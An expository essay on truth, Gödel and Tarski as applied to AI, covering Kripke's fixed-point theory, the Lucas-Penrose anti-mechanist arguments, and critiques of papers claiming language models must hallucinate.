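English has only one word "true", and people often apply it to sentences that contain it. Kripke argues that Tarski's ladder of ever stronger languages does not fit this practice. In his example, President Nixon's former lawyer, John Dean, asserts that everything Nixon says about the Watergate scandal is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. On Tarski's ladder, each statement would have to be in a stronger language than the other, which is impossible. Yet if Dean has said something else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's statement is plainly false.

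Kripke instead leaves some sentences without a truth value. At first, only sentences that do not depend on the word "true" get a value, so "snow is white" is true. At the next stage, "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true as well, and at the stage after that, so does a sentence calling that one true. Once a sentence has a value, it keeps it. After infinitely many stages, the process reaches what Kripke calls a fixed point, where a further stage would add nothing. There, "A is true" has the same value as A, or neither has one. This language contains its own truth predicate, which does not conflict with Tarski's theorem because the theorem assumes that "true" either applies or fails to apply to every sentence.

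The liar has no truth value at this fixed point or any other. "This sentence is true" also has no value at this one, but it is true at some other fixed points and false at others. Kripke also shows that the facts can determine whether a sentence is paradoxical. According to a story he repeats, Bertrand Russell once asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell thought this was the only falsehood Moore had ever told. But if everything else Moore said was true, his answer was paradoxical, not false. So no filter can find every paradoxical sentence by checking the wording alone.

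The problem returns with a "revenge" version of the liar, "This sentence is not true", where "not true" covers sentences without a value as well as false ones. If the sentence has no value, it is not true, which seems to be what it says. In Kripke's language, "the liar is not true" has no value either, so a speaker of that language cannot state that the liar isn't true. As Gaifman (1992) describes the difficulty, we seem unable to express a true conclusion without repeating the sentence whose truth we deny.

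Kripke describes the liar sentence as having no truth value, but he does so in the language of ordinary mathematics, so he still relies on one level of Tarski's hierarchy of languages. *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) keeps a language's truth predicate within that language and changes the logic instead. It argues that we have to reason about such a predicate in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or not true.

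An assistant can avoid false statements without settling this debate by declining to assert either the revenge sentence or its negation.

### Can truth be a training target?

For several reasons, the undefinability of truth does not imply that it is impossible to train an AI system to be truthful or to require it to be.

Asserting a sentence does not require a truth predicate. A calculator can display the correct sum of 2 and 2 without a formula that separates all the true sentences of arithmetic from the false ones. Kripke suggests explaining the word "true" to a learner by saying that we may call a sentence true exactly when we may assert it. Calling a single sentence true therefore adds little to asserting it. The word is more useful for talking about many sentences at once, as in "everything in this manual is true".

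Training data is also finite. One of Tarski's four examples in 1933 was a language with finitely many sentences, and he defined truth for it by listing the true ones. The same definition works for a training set of ten million labeled statements if the labels are correct. The labels could be wrong, or a model could learn the examples and still fail on new questions, but neither problem comes from Tarski's theorem.

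In mathematics, a developer could reward a model when a proof checker confirms its answer, penalize it when the checker confirms the opposite, and do neither when the model answers "I don't know". If the checker's axioms are sound, this scheme never rewards a false answer. Tarski's theorem implies that it also cannot reward every true answer about arithmetic.

A rule against false statements also does not depend on a general definition of truth. Courts convict people of perjury by comparing particular statements with evidence. The adjudicators that Evans and colleagues propose would likewise rule on one challenged statement at a time.

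Pentera's argument that a self-auditing model would need its own truth predicate is stronger, because it concerns a test inside the system. Tarski's theorem shows that if the model's language includes arithmetic, no audit that is a formula of that language can correctly sort all its sentences as true or false. The theorem does not rule out an audit limited to sums or to sentences of low depth.

The theorem applies even less to honesty, because an honest system only has to match its assertions to its beliefs. Suppose researchers count a model as believing whatever it answers under some fixed form of questioning that always finishes. A program can carry out that test, so arithmetic can define the set of sentences the model believes. The sentence "the model does not believe this sentence" then causes no contradiction. If the model believes it, the model has a false belief. Otherwise, the sentence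 is true and the model doesn't believe it. Kripke notes that people would ordinarily take Russell's question in the story about Moore to be about sincerity, not truth, though he suspects that sincerity might lead to paradoxes too.

### Vague, unknown and disputed claims

Outside mathematics, labeling statements as true or false is often difficult for reasons unrelated to Tarski's theorem. "This man is tall" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false if he is slightly above average height, because "tall" is vague. Lake Geneva held a definite number of fish at noon on June 1, 1900, but nobody recorded it. Historians disagree about what caused the First World War, partly because they weigh the same documents differently.

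An assistant can handle these cases by giving the man's height in centimeters, saying that there is no record, or reporting the main positions in a dispute. A stronger formal language would not help with any of them. Sentences of arithmetic, by contrast, are precise, and each is true or false even if nobody knows which or a given theory can neither prove nor disprove it. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* blurs this distinction between truth and provability when it says that the truth value of statements that cannot be proved or disproved "remains indeterminable".

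### Tarski's theorem in recent papers

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) applies Tarski's theorem to systems that generate text, images or other data. The paper considers a series of ever larger systems, each able to do every task the previous one could. It measures a system's ability by the probability that the system can solve a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Its main result is that the gain in ability from one system to the next must shrink toward zero.

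This result follows from the fact that a probability that never falls and cannot exceed 100% must eventually level off, not from mathematical logic. It doesn't determine the level. Gains shrink in a series of systems that solve 90%, 99% and 99.9% of tasks, and also in a series that never gets past 60%.

A separate part of the paper represents each system's reasoning as a formal theory. A system counts as solving a sentence of arithmetic if its theory proves or refutes that sentence. Majumdar concludes that every system in the series leaves some sentence unsolved, and names the undefinability of truth as one possible cause. However, the proof uses only Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem. Tarski's theorem adds no unsolved sentence, because defining truth is a different task from proving or refuting a sentence.

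The proof also contains a gap. Majumdar shows that the system does not settle a certain sentence by formal proof, notes that the sentences it does settle this way are a subset of the tasks it solves, and infers that it does not solve the sentence at all. But the system might solve the sentence in some other way. The argument needs the further assumption that the system can solve a sentence of arithmetic only by proof in its theory.

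Even with that assumption, the conclusion is not about truthfulness. Majumdar assumes the theories are consistent, but not that they are sound. A consistent theory can prove a false sentence, and that sentence would count as solved under the definition. An assistant that replied "I don't know" would get no credit, although it said nothing false.

A companion paper, *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (Majumdar, 2026), applies Tarski's theorem to communication channels. It claims that no formula can define truth even for sentences of the form "channel e can carry information at rate q or more". But the paper's formal language already has a formula for this statement, Cap(e, q). A sentence of this form is true exactly when Cap(e, q) holds for its channel and rate, so Cap(e, q) defines truth for all such sentences. Tarski's theorem rules out a single truth predicate covering every sentence of the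 language, and the paper wrongly extends this to a narrow class.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) offers a "Tarski-style" result about formulas meant to identify artificial general intelligence. It argues that if such a formula were correct, a program could determine which systems qualify by searching for proofs, and that no such program can exist. This argument is about decidability, and a formula can correctly define a set even when no program can determine what belongs to it. For example, a formula can define the set of programs that run forever, although no program can determine which programs are in that set.

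## What went wrong when Gödel's theorem was used against machine minds?

Philosophers and mathematicians have used Gödel's theorem to argue that the human mind is not a machine. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published the best-known version of the argument in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended other versions in two popular books. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, reports that most philosophers and logicians find these arguments unconvincing but disagree about what is wrong with them. Several of the mistakes also appear in more recent arguments about AI and truth.

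### Turing on fallible machines

Turing anticipated the dispute in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was asking that machines be forgiven their mistakes as mathematicians are, though out of context the remark sounds like a theorem against truthful AI. A machine that must never be wrong will sometimes have to give no answer, while a mathematician with the same problem tries new methods and makes blunders along the way. Turing added that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to be infallible.

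In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed what he called the mathematical objection, that every machine fails on some question while a human mind does not. He replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of this limit. He added that people give wrong answers too often to take much pride in showing that a machine is wrong, and that someone who does so has won only a "petty triumph" over that machine, not over all machines at once.

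### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a cautious conclusion of his own in a lecture in 1951. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reconstructs it in terms of an idealized human mind, which has unlimited time and memory and proves only truths. Gödel argued that at least one of these statements must hold:

- No machine can list exactly the mathematical sentences that the idealized mind can prove.
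- Some mathematical sentences are absolutely undecidable, meaning that even the idealized mind can neither prove nor refute them.

To see why, suppose the first statement is false. Then some machine lists exactly what the mind can prove. Everything on the list is true, so the machine corresponds to a sound theory. By Gödel's first theorem, that theory leaves some sentence of arithmetic unsettled. The mind can prove only what is on the list, so it cannot settle the sentence either, and the second statement holds.

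Gödel called this either-or conclusion a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the first statement is true and the second false, but did not think he could prove either belief. A proof that the mind is not a machine would first need a solution to the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. He thought it possible, but very unlikely, that a theorem-proving machine equal to human mathematical intuition exists. If one does, his theorems imply that we either do not know exactly which machine it is or do not know that it works correctly.

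The logician George Boolos, quoted in Feferman's *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), saw a gap even in Gödel's careful version. He thought it was not obvious what it means to say that somebody's mind is a finite machine. Even if a Turing machine can represent a person's theorem-proving, that doesn't settle how the machine represents it.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed to prove what Gödel only believed. His argument uses a theory's Gödel sentence, a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the theory cannot prove it. We can set it out in five steps:

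1. A machine follows definite rules from definite starting information, so the sentences that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal theory.
2. If this theory is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
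5. The same reasoning works against every machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

An engineer could add the missing Gödel sentence to the machine, or add a routine that keeps generating such sentences. Lucas correctly replied that the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the believer in machine minds names a particular machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do. He answered Turing's remark about petty triumphs by saying that he did not need to defeat all machines at once, because the question was whether any single machine is the same as a mind. He conceded that machines outdo people in other ways, and that the question each machine fails on is a niggling one.

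Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies directly to machines. Looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that he had used Gödel's theorem because it also raises questions about truth.

### The missing premise

Most of the criticism concerns step 3. Gödel's proof shows that *if* the theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, responding to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, pointed out that the machine can prove this conditional too. Even Peano arithmetic proves it. To conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, a person also has to know that the theory is consistent, and a machine given that information could draw the same conclusion.

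We have good reasons to believe Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas has to recognize the consistency of whatever machine his opponent names, which can be far harder. Koellner's example is the theory made of Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a certain program never stops. If the program stops, Peano arithmetic can prove this by tracing the run, and the new theory contradicts itself. If the program never stops, all the axioms are true, so the theory is consistent. The theory is therefore consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was.

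The same is true of any other program. A person who could recognize the consistency of every consistent theory could therefore recognize every program that runs forever, which no machine can do. If Lucas assumes from the start that people have this ability, he has assumed his conclusion.

A person who asserted the Gödel sentence of every machine, without checking for consistency, would assert some false sentences. An inconsistent machine proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is true only if the machine does not prove it. To avoid these errors, the person would have to separate the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones, and Cheng gives a proof that no program can do this.

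Cheng also discusses a result from the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski that applies to any mechanical version of Lucas's method. Suppose a program names, for each consistent machine, a sentence that the machine does not produce. Then the sentences the program names contradict each other. If they did not, a machine that lists them all would be consistent, and the program would have to name a sentence missing from that list. This is impossible, because the list contains every sentence the program names.

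If Lucas replied that he does not follow a program, he would be assuming what he set out to prove. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility, which Gödel had already noticed, that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

### Are people consistent?

Lucas knew that his argument required minds to be consistent, partly because Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so Gödel's method cannot produce one that it fails to prove. Lucas answered that human contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", since we withdraw one of two conflicting statements when someone points out the conflict, and we are not willing to assert just anything. He also thought that a mind can properly affirm its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent theory from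 proving its own consistency by its formal rules, but Lucas thought that people can step outside the rules and give informal reasons.

This compares people at their best with machines as they are. If a person's slips do not count because the person would correct them, neither should the slips of a program that corrects itself. Lucas considered a program that discards the longer of two proofs when they contradict each other. He rejected it as arbitrary, because a reasonable person gives up the faulty axiom or rule instead of ignoring it whenever it causes trouble. But a program can also give up an axiom. Lucas said that a self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. He was right if its corrections lead to a consistent theory, but neither the machine nor the person has a proof that they will.

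Lucas's conclusion also excludes less than it seems to, because it still allows engineers to build a mind. He allowed that a very complicated system of valves and relays might one day get Gödel's questions right. He wrote that such a system would no longer be a machine in his sense, and that its builders would have created a mind.

### An algorithm nobody can check

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at much greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that, if the argument works, it is impossible even in principle to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people.

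Penrose's carefully worded first conclusion was that human mathematicians do not discover mathematical truths by using an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Chalmers (1995) accepts this in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. But supporters of AI can still take the obvious position that our reasoning follows a sound algorithm that we cannot know to be sound.

Penrose argued against this position by imagining the algorithm as a list of axioms and rules. He reasoned that we would recognize each axiom as true, since the algorithm relies on it and is supposed to match our own reasoning. We would also recognize each rule as valid, because mathematicians would not rely on a dubious one. We would then know that the whole algorithm is sound.

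Chalmers objects that the algorithm might instead be a simulation of an entire brain, or a neural network that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Any such program can be converted into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original program. People could be using a perfectly reliable procedure that is too complex for them to analyze.

Penrose (1996) replied that such an algorithm is logically possible but far-fetched. It would have to answer subtle questions that the axioms of ZF cannot settle, and answering them would not have helped our remote ancestors survive. He found it more plausible that evolution favored a general ability to understand, which he took to be beyond computation. Whether or not this is good biology, the argument no longer rests on Gödel's theorem, and it needs a separate reason why a general ability to understand could not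 be computational.

Penrose also rejected the reply that mathematicians could be computers because they make mistakes. He argued that mathematicians can correct their errors, which they judge against an ideal standard of proof, and asked how they could approach a standard beyond computation if they were only computers. But a program can approach something it cannot compute. For example, the process from the last section eventually labels every statement of the form "program P stops" correctly, though it never marks a label as final.

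### The objections of a logician who agreed

The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he wrote that Penrose's Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen this conviction.

Feferman found several logical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. One of them shows why consistency is not enough for someone who wants to go beyond a theory by repeatedly adding Gödel sentences. If we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the resulting theory is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. Adding the true statement that this new theory is consistent then makes it inconsistent, because that statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This cannot happen if the theory we extend is sound, but then we need to know that it is sound.

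Another problem was that Penrose used the word "sound" in two senses, as Feferman noticed. Sometimes it meant that a theory is right whenever it proves that some program never stops, and sometimes that it is right about all of arithmetic. Gödel's theorem needs only the first, weaker property. Penrose argued that we can know a theory has the stronger one because we grasp what the theory is about, including the infinite sets of set theory. Feferman replied that few philosophers of mathematics share this confidence in set theory, and that logicians can sometimes establish a theory's consistency by reducing it to the consistency of a more trustworthy theory.

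He did not think the technical errors alone defeated Penrose's wider case. Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford took the point about language further in *Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism* (1998), arguing that Penrose's reasoning depends on shifting between precise and loose senses of its key terms.

### Being a machine without knowing which

Koellner asks what follows if the idealized mind has powers far beyond any real person's. It knows every truth of pure logic, even those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. It draws every logical consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. Koellner combines these principles with Peano arithmetic and Tarski's rules for truth.

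The logician William Reinhardt had shown in the 1980s that Gödel's disjunction is provable from these principles. He and Timothy Carlson also determined which claims about machines are compatible with them:

| Claim | Compatible with the principles? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the idealized mind can know. | Yes |
| The idealized mind can know that there is such a machine. | Yes |
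| There is a particular machine that the idealized mind can know to be its equal. | No |

Reinhardt proved the first and third results, and Carlson proved the second in 2000. Gödel's theorem rules out the claim in the third row, but Lucas and Penrose needed to rule out the claim in the first. An idealized mind could know that it is some machine without knowing which, just as most people know that they were born on some day of the week without knowing which day.

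Koellner gave the mind such strong powers in order to be generous to Lucas and Penrose. If the principles allow even this mind to be a machine, then no argument that uses only those principles can show that it isn't one. Anyone who wants to show that the mind is not a machine has to add an assumption and defend it.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which most of the early reviewers missed. It does not require anyone to examine an algorithm and recognize it as sound. In the form that Penrose gave it in 1996, it goes roughly like this:

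1. Suppose that a formal theory F captures all the methods of mathematical proof that are open to me. For short, "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. If I add the statement "I am F" to F, the larger theory F′ is also sound, since by supposition the statement is true.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should be able to do whatever I can do with that supposition.
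6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal theory.

Chalmers did not find the kind of obvious flaw that spoils Lucas's argument. He came to think the problem was in step 2, where I claim to know that my own methods are sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he showed that this claim leads to a contradiction even without assuming that I am a formal theory.

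Chalmers imagines a reasoner who knows basic arithmetic, is aware of its own beliefs, knows that it believes whatever follows from them, and is certain that it does not believe a contradiction. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can now argue as follows:

1. If I believed G, I would also believe that I believe it.
2. I would also believe that I do *not* believe G, because G is equivalent to that.
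3. I would then believe a contradiction. I am certain that I do not, so I do not believe G.
4. "I do not believe G" is equivalent to G, so G is true.

Once it reaches this conclusion, the reasoner believes G, and by the first three steps it believes a contradiction. This holds whether the reasoner is a person or a program. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound but cannot know it with the complete certainty that Penrose's argument requires.

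Penrose replied that a reasoner can trust itself as long as it asserts only certain kinds of sentences. He limited his argument to statements of the form "this program never stops." His example was an imaginary reasoner that always knows whether such a statement is true and asserts no other kind. It can privately believe in its own soundness without contradiction because it never has to assert Chalmers's G, which is not a statement of this form.

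That answers Chalmers's derivation, but the argument still has to reason from "I am F", which is not a statement that some program never stops. Logicians have therefore tried to formalize the whole argument in a theory of truth and knowledge. Shapiro's *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* finds that the argument seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to all sentences. If so, its premises are inconsistent. The usual restrictions on these notions either break the argument or add assumptions that a believer in machine minds does not have to accept. Stern's *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. Stern does construct a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but he considers the resulting argument implausible.

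In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner uses a theory called DTK, whose truth predicate also applies to sentences about truth. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument fails there. According to Cheng's summary, DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction, even when both concern only arithmetic. Koellner suspects that "the mind is not a machine" may be absolutely undecidable.

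Corradini and Galvan are more sympathetic in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022). They conclude that if a formal theory did match the human mind in arithmetic, the mind would still know at least one truth that the theory could not derive. But that truth would not be about arithmetic, and Lucas wanted an arithmetical question that the machine could not answer.

### A checklist

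The errors in this debate can occur in any argument from Gödel's theorem, including arguments that AI systems cannot be truthful. There are five to look for:

1. **Assuming soundness without proof.** Lucas had to assume that the machine was consistent before he could declare its Gödel sentence true. Papers on AI often begin with "any consistent system", but nobody has shown that everything a given chatbot asserts is consistent, and chatbots do contradict themselves.
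2. **Exchanging the quantifiers.** "There is no machine that I can know myself to be" does not imply "there is no machine that I am". Gumbau Mezquita's step from "no procedure works for every system" to "this system is undecidable" is a mistake of the same family.
3. **Treating a worst case as the ordinary case.** We construct a Gödel sentence from a description of the very machine that it defeats. A machine's failure on that sentence tells us nothing about how often it errs on questions about medicine or tax law.
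4. **Holding people to a lower standard.** McCullough proposed the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose". If Penrose's unassailable beliefs are all true, so is the sentence, but he cannot unassailably believe it. Penrose protested that he was talking about the shared methods of mathematicians, not about his own beliefs. Even so, the example shows that it takes no computer to produce such a sentence. The comparison between people and trusted AI systems in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* needs the same check.
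5. **Moving from a formal model to the world without argument.** A theory with one contradiction proves every sentence, but a chatbot that contradicts itself about the boiling point of water does not go on to assert everything. Gödel's theorem applies to a chatbot only once somebody has specified which of its outputs count as theorems and shown that they behave like the theorems of a formal theory.

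### Machines that prove theorems

Some participants in the debate also predicted what machines would be able to do. Feferman wrote in 1995 that mathematicians find proofs by combining heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and that machines cannot share the understanding this requires. Penrose wrote a dialogue for *Shadows of the Mind* in which a robot discusses its own mathematical abilities. In 1996 he said he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could ever talk as fluently and intelligently as this one.

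Chatbots now hold such conversations every day, and AI systems have settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. In May 2026 a model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the proof also has a computer-checkable version in Lean.

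In November 2026, a proof produced with AI showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so Koellner's example theory is consistent. Lucas thought people could recognize that a theory is consistent when machines could not, but here people learned it with a machine's help.

None of this contradicts Gödel. His theorem implies that the usual axioms, if consistent, leave some sentences unsettled, but it does not imply that any of these famous conjectures is among them. A conjecture can stay open for a century because the usual axioms do not settle it or because nobody has found a proof, and these stayed open because nobody had found a proof. If Lean's axioms are consistent, they leave other sentences unsettled, including the statement that those axioms are consistent.

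Gödel's theorem did not rule out these successes either. If a sentence has a proof, even Searcher, the simple program that tries one proof after another, would find it given enough time. AI systems have added a much faster way to find good candidates. Gödel allowed for a machine that equals human mathematical intuition, and Lucas expected machines to outdo people in nearly every respect, so the new results don't refute their positions. The results do count against Feferman's prediction. The machines may not understand mathematics in his sense, but they have found proofs that he thought required understanding.

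## Do the proofs that language models must hallucinate apply to real ones?

Gödel's and Turing's theorems allow a truthful machine to answer "I don't know", yet several papers claim to prove that every language model must hallucinate. Most of them build on *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). Its theorems are correct, but they concern a special definition of hallucination, and applying them to chatbots takes a further step.

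### A truth built to contradict the model

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that accepts any text as input and always finishes with some text as output. Training changes the program, so each model has a series of states, one before training and one after each training example. A "ground truth" function f gives the only correct output, f(s), for each input s. They call the complete list of inputs with their correct outputs a "formal world".

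They define a model as hallucinating if each of its states gives a wrong output for at least one input. A model avoids this only if training at some point produces a state that agrees with f on every possible input. A model with one error among infinitely many answers therefore counts as hallucinating, just like a model that is always wrong.

Their Theorem 1 covers any collection of models that a program can list. It states that there is a computable ground truth on which all of these models hallucinate. The proof is a diagonal argument:

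1. Put all the states of all the models into one list: state 0, state 1, state 2 and so on.
2. Put all possible inputs into another list.
3. Run state 0 on input 0, and define the correct output as some other text. Do the same for state 1 on input 1, state 2 on input 2, and so on.

State 0 is now wrong about input 0, state 1 is wrong about input 1, and no state agrees with f everywhere.

Theorem 2 constructs a ground truth that every state gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. For each input, we choose a correct output that differs from the outputs of all states up to that number, so for input 5 it differs from the outputs of states 0 to 5. State 5 is therefore wrong about input 5 and every later input. Theorem 3 applies the same construction to a list that contains only one model, so for every model there is a ground truth on which it errs infinitely often.

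*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* restates Theorem 2 with a faulty proof. The proof chooses which model to contradict at input k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. The theorem is true, and we can repair the proof by contradicting the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, which contradicts each model infinitely often.

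### One world and all possible worlds

Suppose one of the states answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and the construction reaches that state at that question. The construction then defines "Paris" as wrong, even though Paris is the capital of France whatever a model outputs. The theorem shows only that some possible assignment of correct answers conflicts with the model, which doesn't mean the actual correct answers do. Similarly, if we write down a prediction for every future toss of a coin, some possible sequence of tosses would contradict all of them, but the coin need not land that way.

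Xu and colleagues prove that no single training procedure can succeed for every ground truth. They infer that hallucination must also be inevitable in the real world, because the formal world "is a part of the real world". This doesn't follow, because a developer needs a procedure to succeed only for the actual ground truth.

Their appendix even includes a proof that some model can learn the ground truth perfectly from finitely many examples if the ground truth belongs to a collection of computable functions that a program can list. The model can go through the list and use the first function that fits all the examples so far. As long as the examples eventually cover every input, each wrong function will conflict with some example, and the model will settle on a correct function.

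Some real questions do work like the diagonal construction. If we ask a model "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", both "yes" and "no" are false answers. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. The paper counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task, though it is not a false statement.

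*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also gives a stronger argument, in which the correct answers do not depend on the model. Suppose a model always answers either "stops" or "runs forever" when given a program, and is wrong about only finitely many programs. We could correct those answers with a lookup table, and the result would be Predictor, which cannot exist. A model that always answers is therefore wrong about infinitely many programs. Again, the argument fails if the model may say "I don't know".

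The assumption that each question has only one right answer matters less. "Name a river in France" has many right answers, but Shi and colleagues prove a version of the diagonal theorem in which every output is correct except the model's most probable one. However, no such theorem can hold if "I don't know" is always acceptable, because a model that always gives that answer is never wrong.

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they add that a model that answers any question outside its training data "will hallucinate in some formal world". This is true, but those formal worlds include ones in which Paris is not the capital of France, so an answer can count as a hallucination in one of them and still be correct in the real world.

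They also concede that Theorem 3 does not apply to models that use databases, calculators or search engines, because these tools supply information about the ground truth beyond the training examples. This may concede too much, because a model and a fixed database together are a single program, and we can construct a ground truth that contradicts it. Shi and colleagues describe looking things up as an "absolute escape" from hallucination, but they prove this only for a database that is correct by definition, and some of the pages that real search engines return are wrong.

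### Experiments with five models

Xu and colleagues also tested five models from Meta and OpenAI between December 2023 and May 2024. In one experiment, they asked each model to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b, or from a, b and c. The models had to answer without writing code. A model passed if at least one of three attempts contained all the right strings and no others. The table gives the greatest length at which each model passed.

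| Model | Letters a and b | Letters a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 5, but it failed the same task with x, y and z |

All five models failed to list the 128 strings of length 7 made from a and b. Xu and colleagues see this as support for their theory. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length must fail once the strings are long enough. But the theory does not determine the length at which failure begins. The 128 strings total only 896 characters, well within what these models could write, and a few lines of code can print them.

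Another experiment disguised the ordering of binary numbers by writing "b" for 0, "a" for 1 and "$" for "is less than". After seeing examples, the models had to label ten statements as true, false or unknown. No model succeeded in any of its three attempts. When the statements involved strings missing from the examples, answering "unknown" every time counted as success, although the definition of hallucination gives no credit for abstaining.

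In a third experiment, five models had to identify the first, second or fifth character of a string. Xu and colleagues chose this task to illustrate their positive theorem, because a model can learn it perfectly. All five models could find the first character, but none could reliably find the fifth in strings of 256 characters or more. Computability theory doesn't rule out success on this task, so the errors must have another cause.

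### Banerjee's five assertions

Banerjee and colleagues give a separate argument for each stage of a model's work, from training to fact-checking. They start by correctly claiming that no training dataset can contain every true fact, but an incomplete dataset doesn't force a model to say anything false. To get a hallucination, they have the model state that there are true facts outside its training data. The statement is true, but they count it as a hallucination because the training data cannot verify it.

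Their second and third claims are that no model can always retrieve the right fact or recognize what a user means. They treat both tasks as deciding, for any Turing machine and any string, whether the machine accepts that string and no other. No program can do this for every machine. However, a program can find a fact in a finite database by checking the entries one by one, without analyzing arbitrary machines.

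The fourth claim is that a model could generate anything when it writes its answer. Banerjee and colleagues infer this from the fact that no program can predict, for every language model, whether it will stop, which they take to mean that a model cannot predict what it will generate. But a system can produce correct output without predicting it first, as a pocket calculator does when it adds. A system can also check a finished draft before showing it to the user.

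Their last claim is that fact-checking cannot remove every hallucination. Here they count any difference in characters between a model's output and an ideal model's output as a hallucination. If the ideal model writes "Paris", then a model that writes "The capital is Paris" has hallucinated.

They illustrate all five assertions with a single prompt, which they gave to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models had to write a five-word sentence, precede it with announcements of how many words were left, and keep adding announcements until no more were mathematically possible. Another announcement can always be added, and they say the ideal response would have to begin "at infinity". No finite text could satisfy the prompt, but a model could truthfully reply that the instructions never end.

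Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the probability of hallucination is never zero. This is easy to accept for a model that gives every possible text some probability, since some of those texts are false. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make the same point but add that hallucinations will be rare if the model gives false texts little probability. A useful theory therefore has to estimate how often hallucinations occur.

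### Infinitely many errors, one chance in a million

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, begin their reply to Xu by strengthening the negative result. They construct a single ground truth on which every possible language model errs infinitely often. They list all computable models and define the correct output for input i as the first text that none of the models 1 to i produces for that input. Model k is then wrong about input k and every later input. No program can compute this ground truth, because such a program would be a language model that makes no errors.

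| Result | Models covered | What the ground truth depends on | Inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Any collection a program can list | The models in the collection | At least one for each state |
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Any collection a program can list | The models in the collection | Infinitely many |
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Any one model | That model | Infinitely many |
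| Suzuki and colleagues, negative theorem | All computable models | The list of all computable models | Infinitely many |

Suzuki and colleagues then prove that there is a training method that, with enough correct examples, makes the probability of error as small as we like. This holds for any ground truth, including the one just described, and any fixed distribution of questions.

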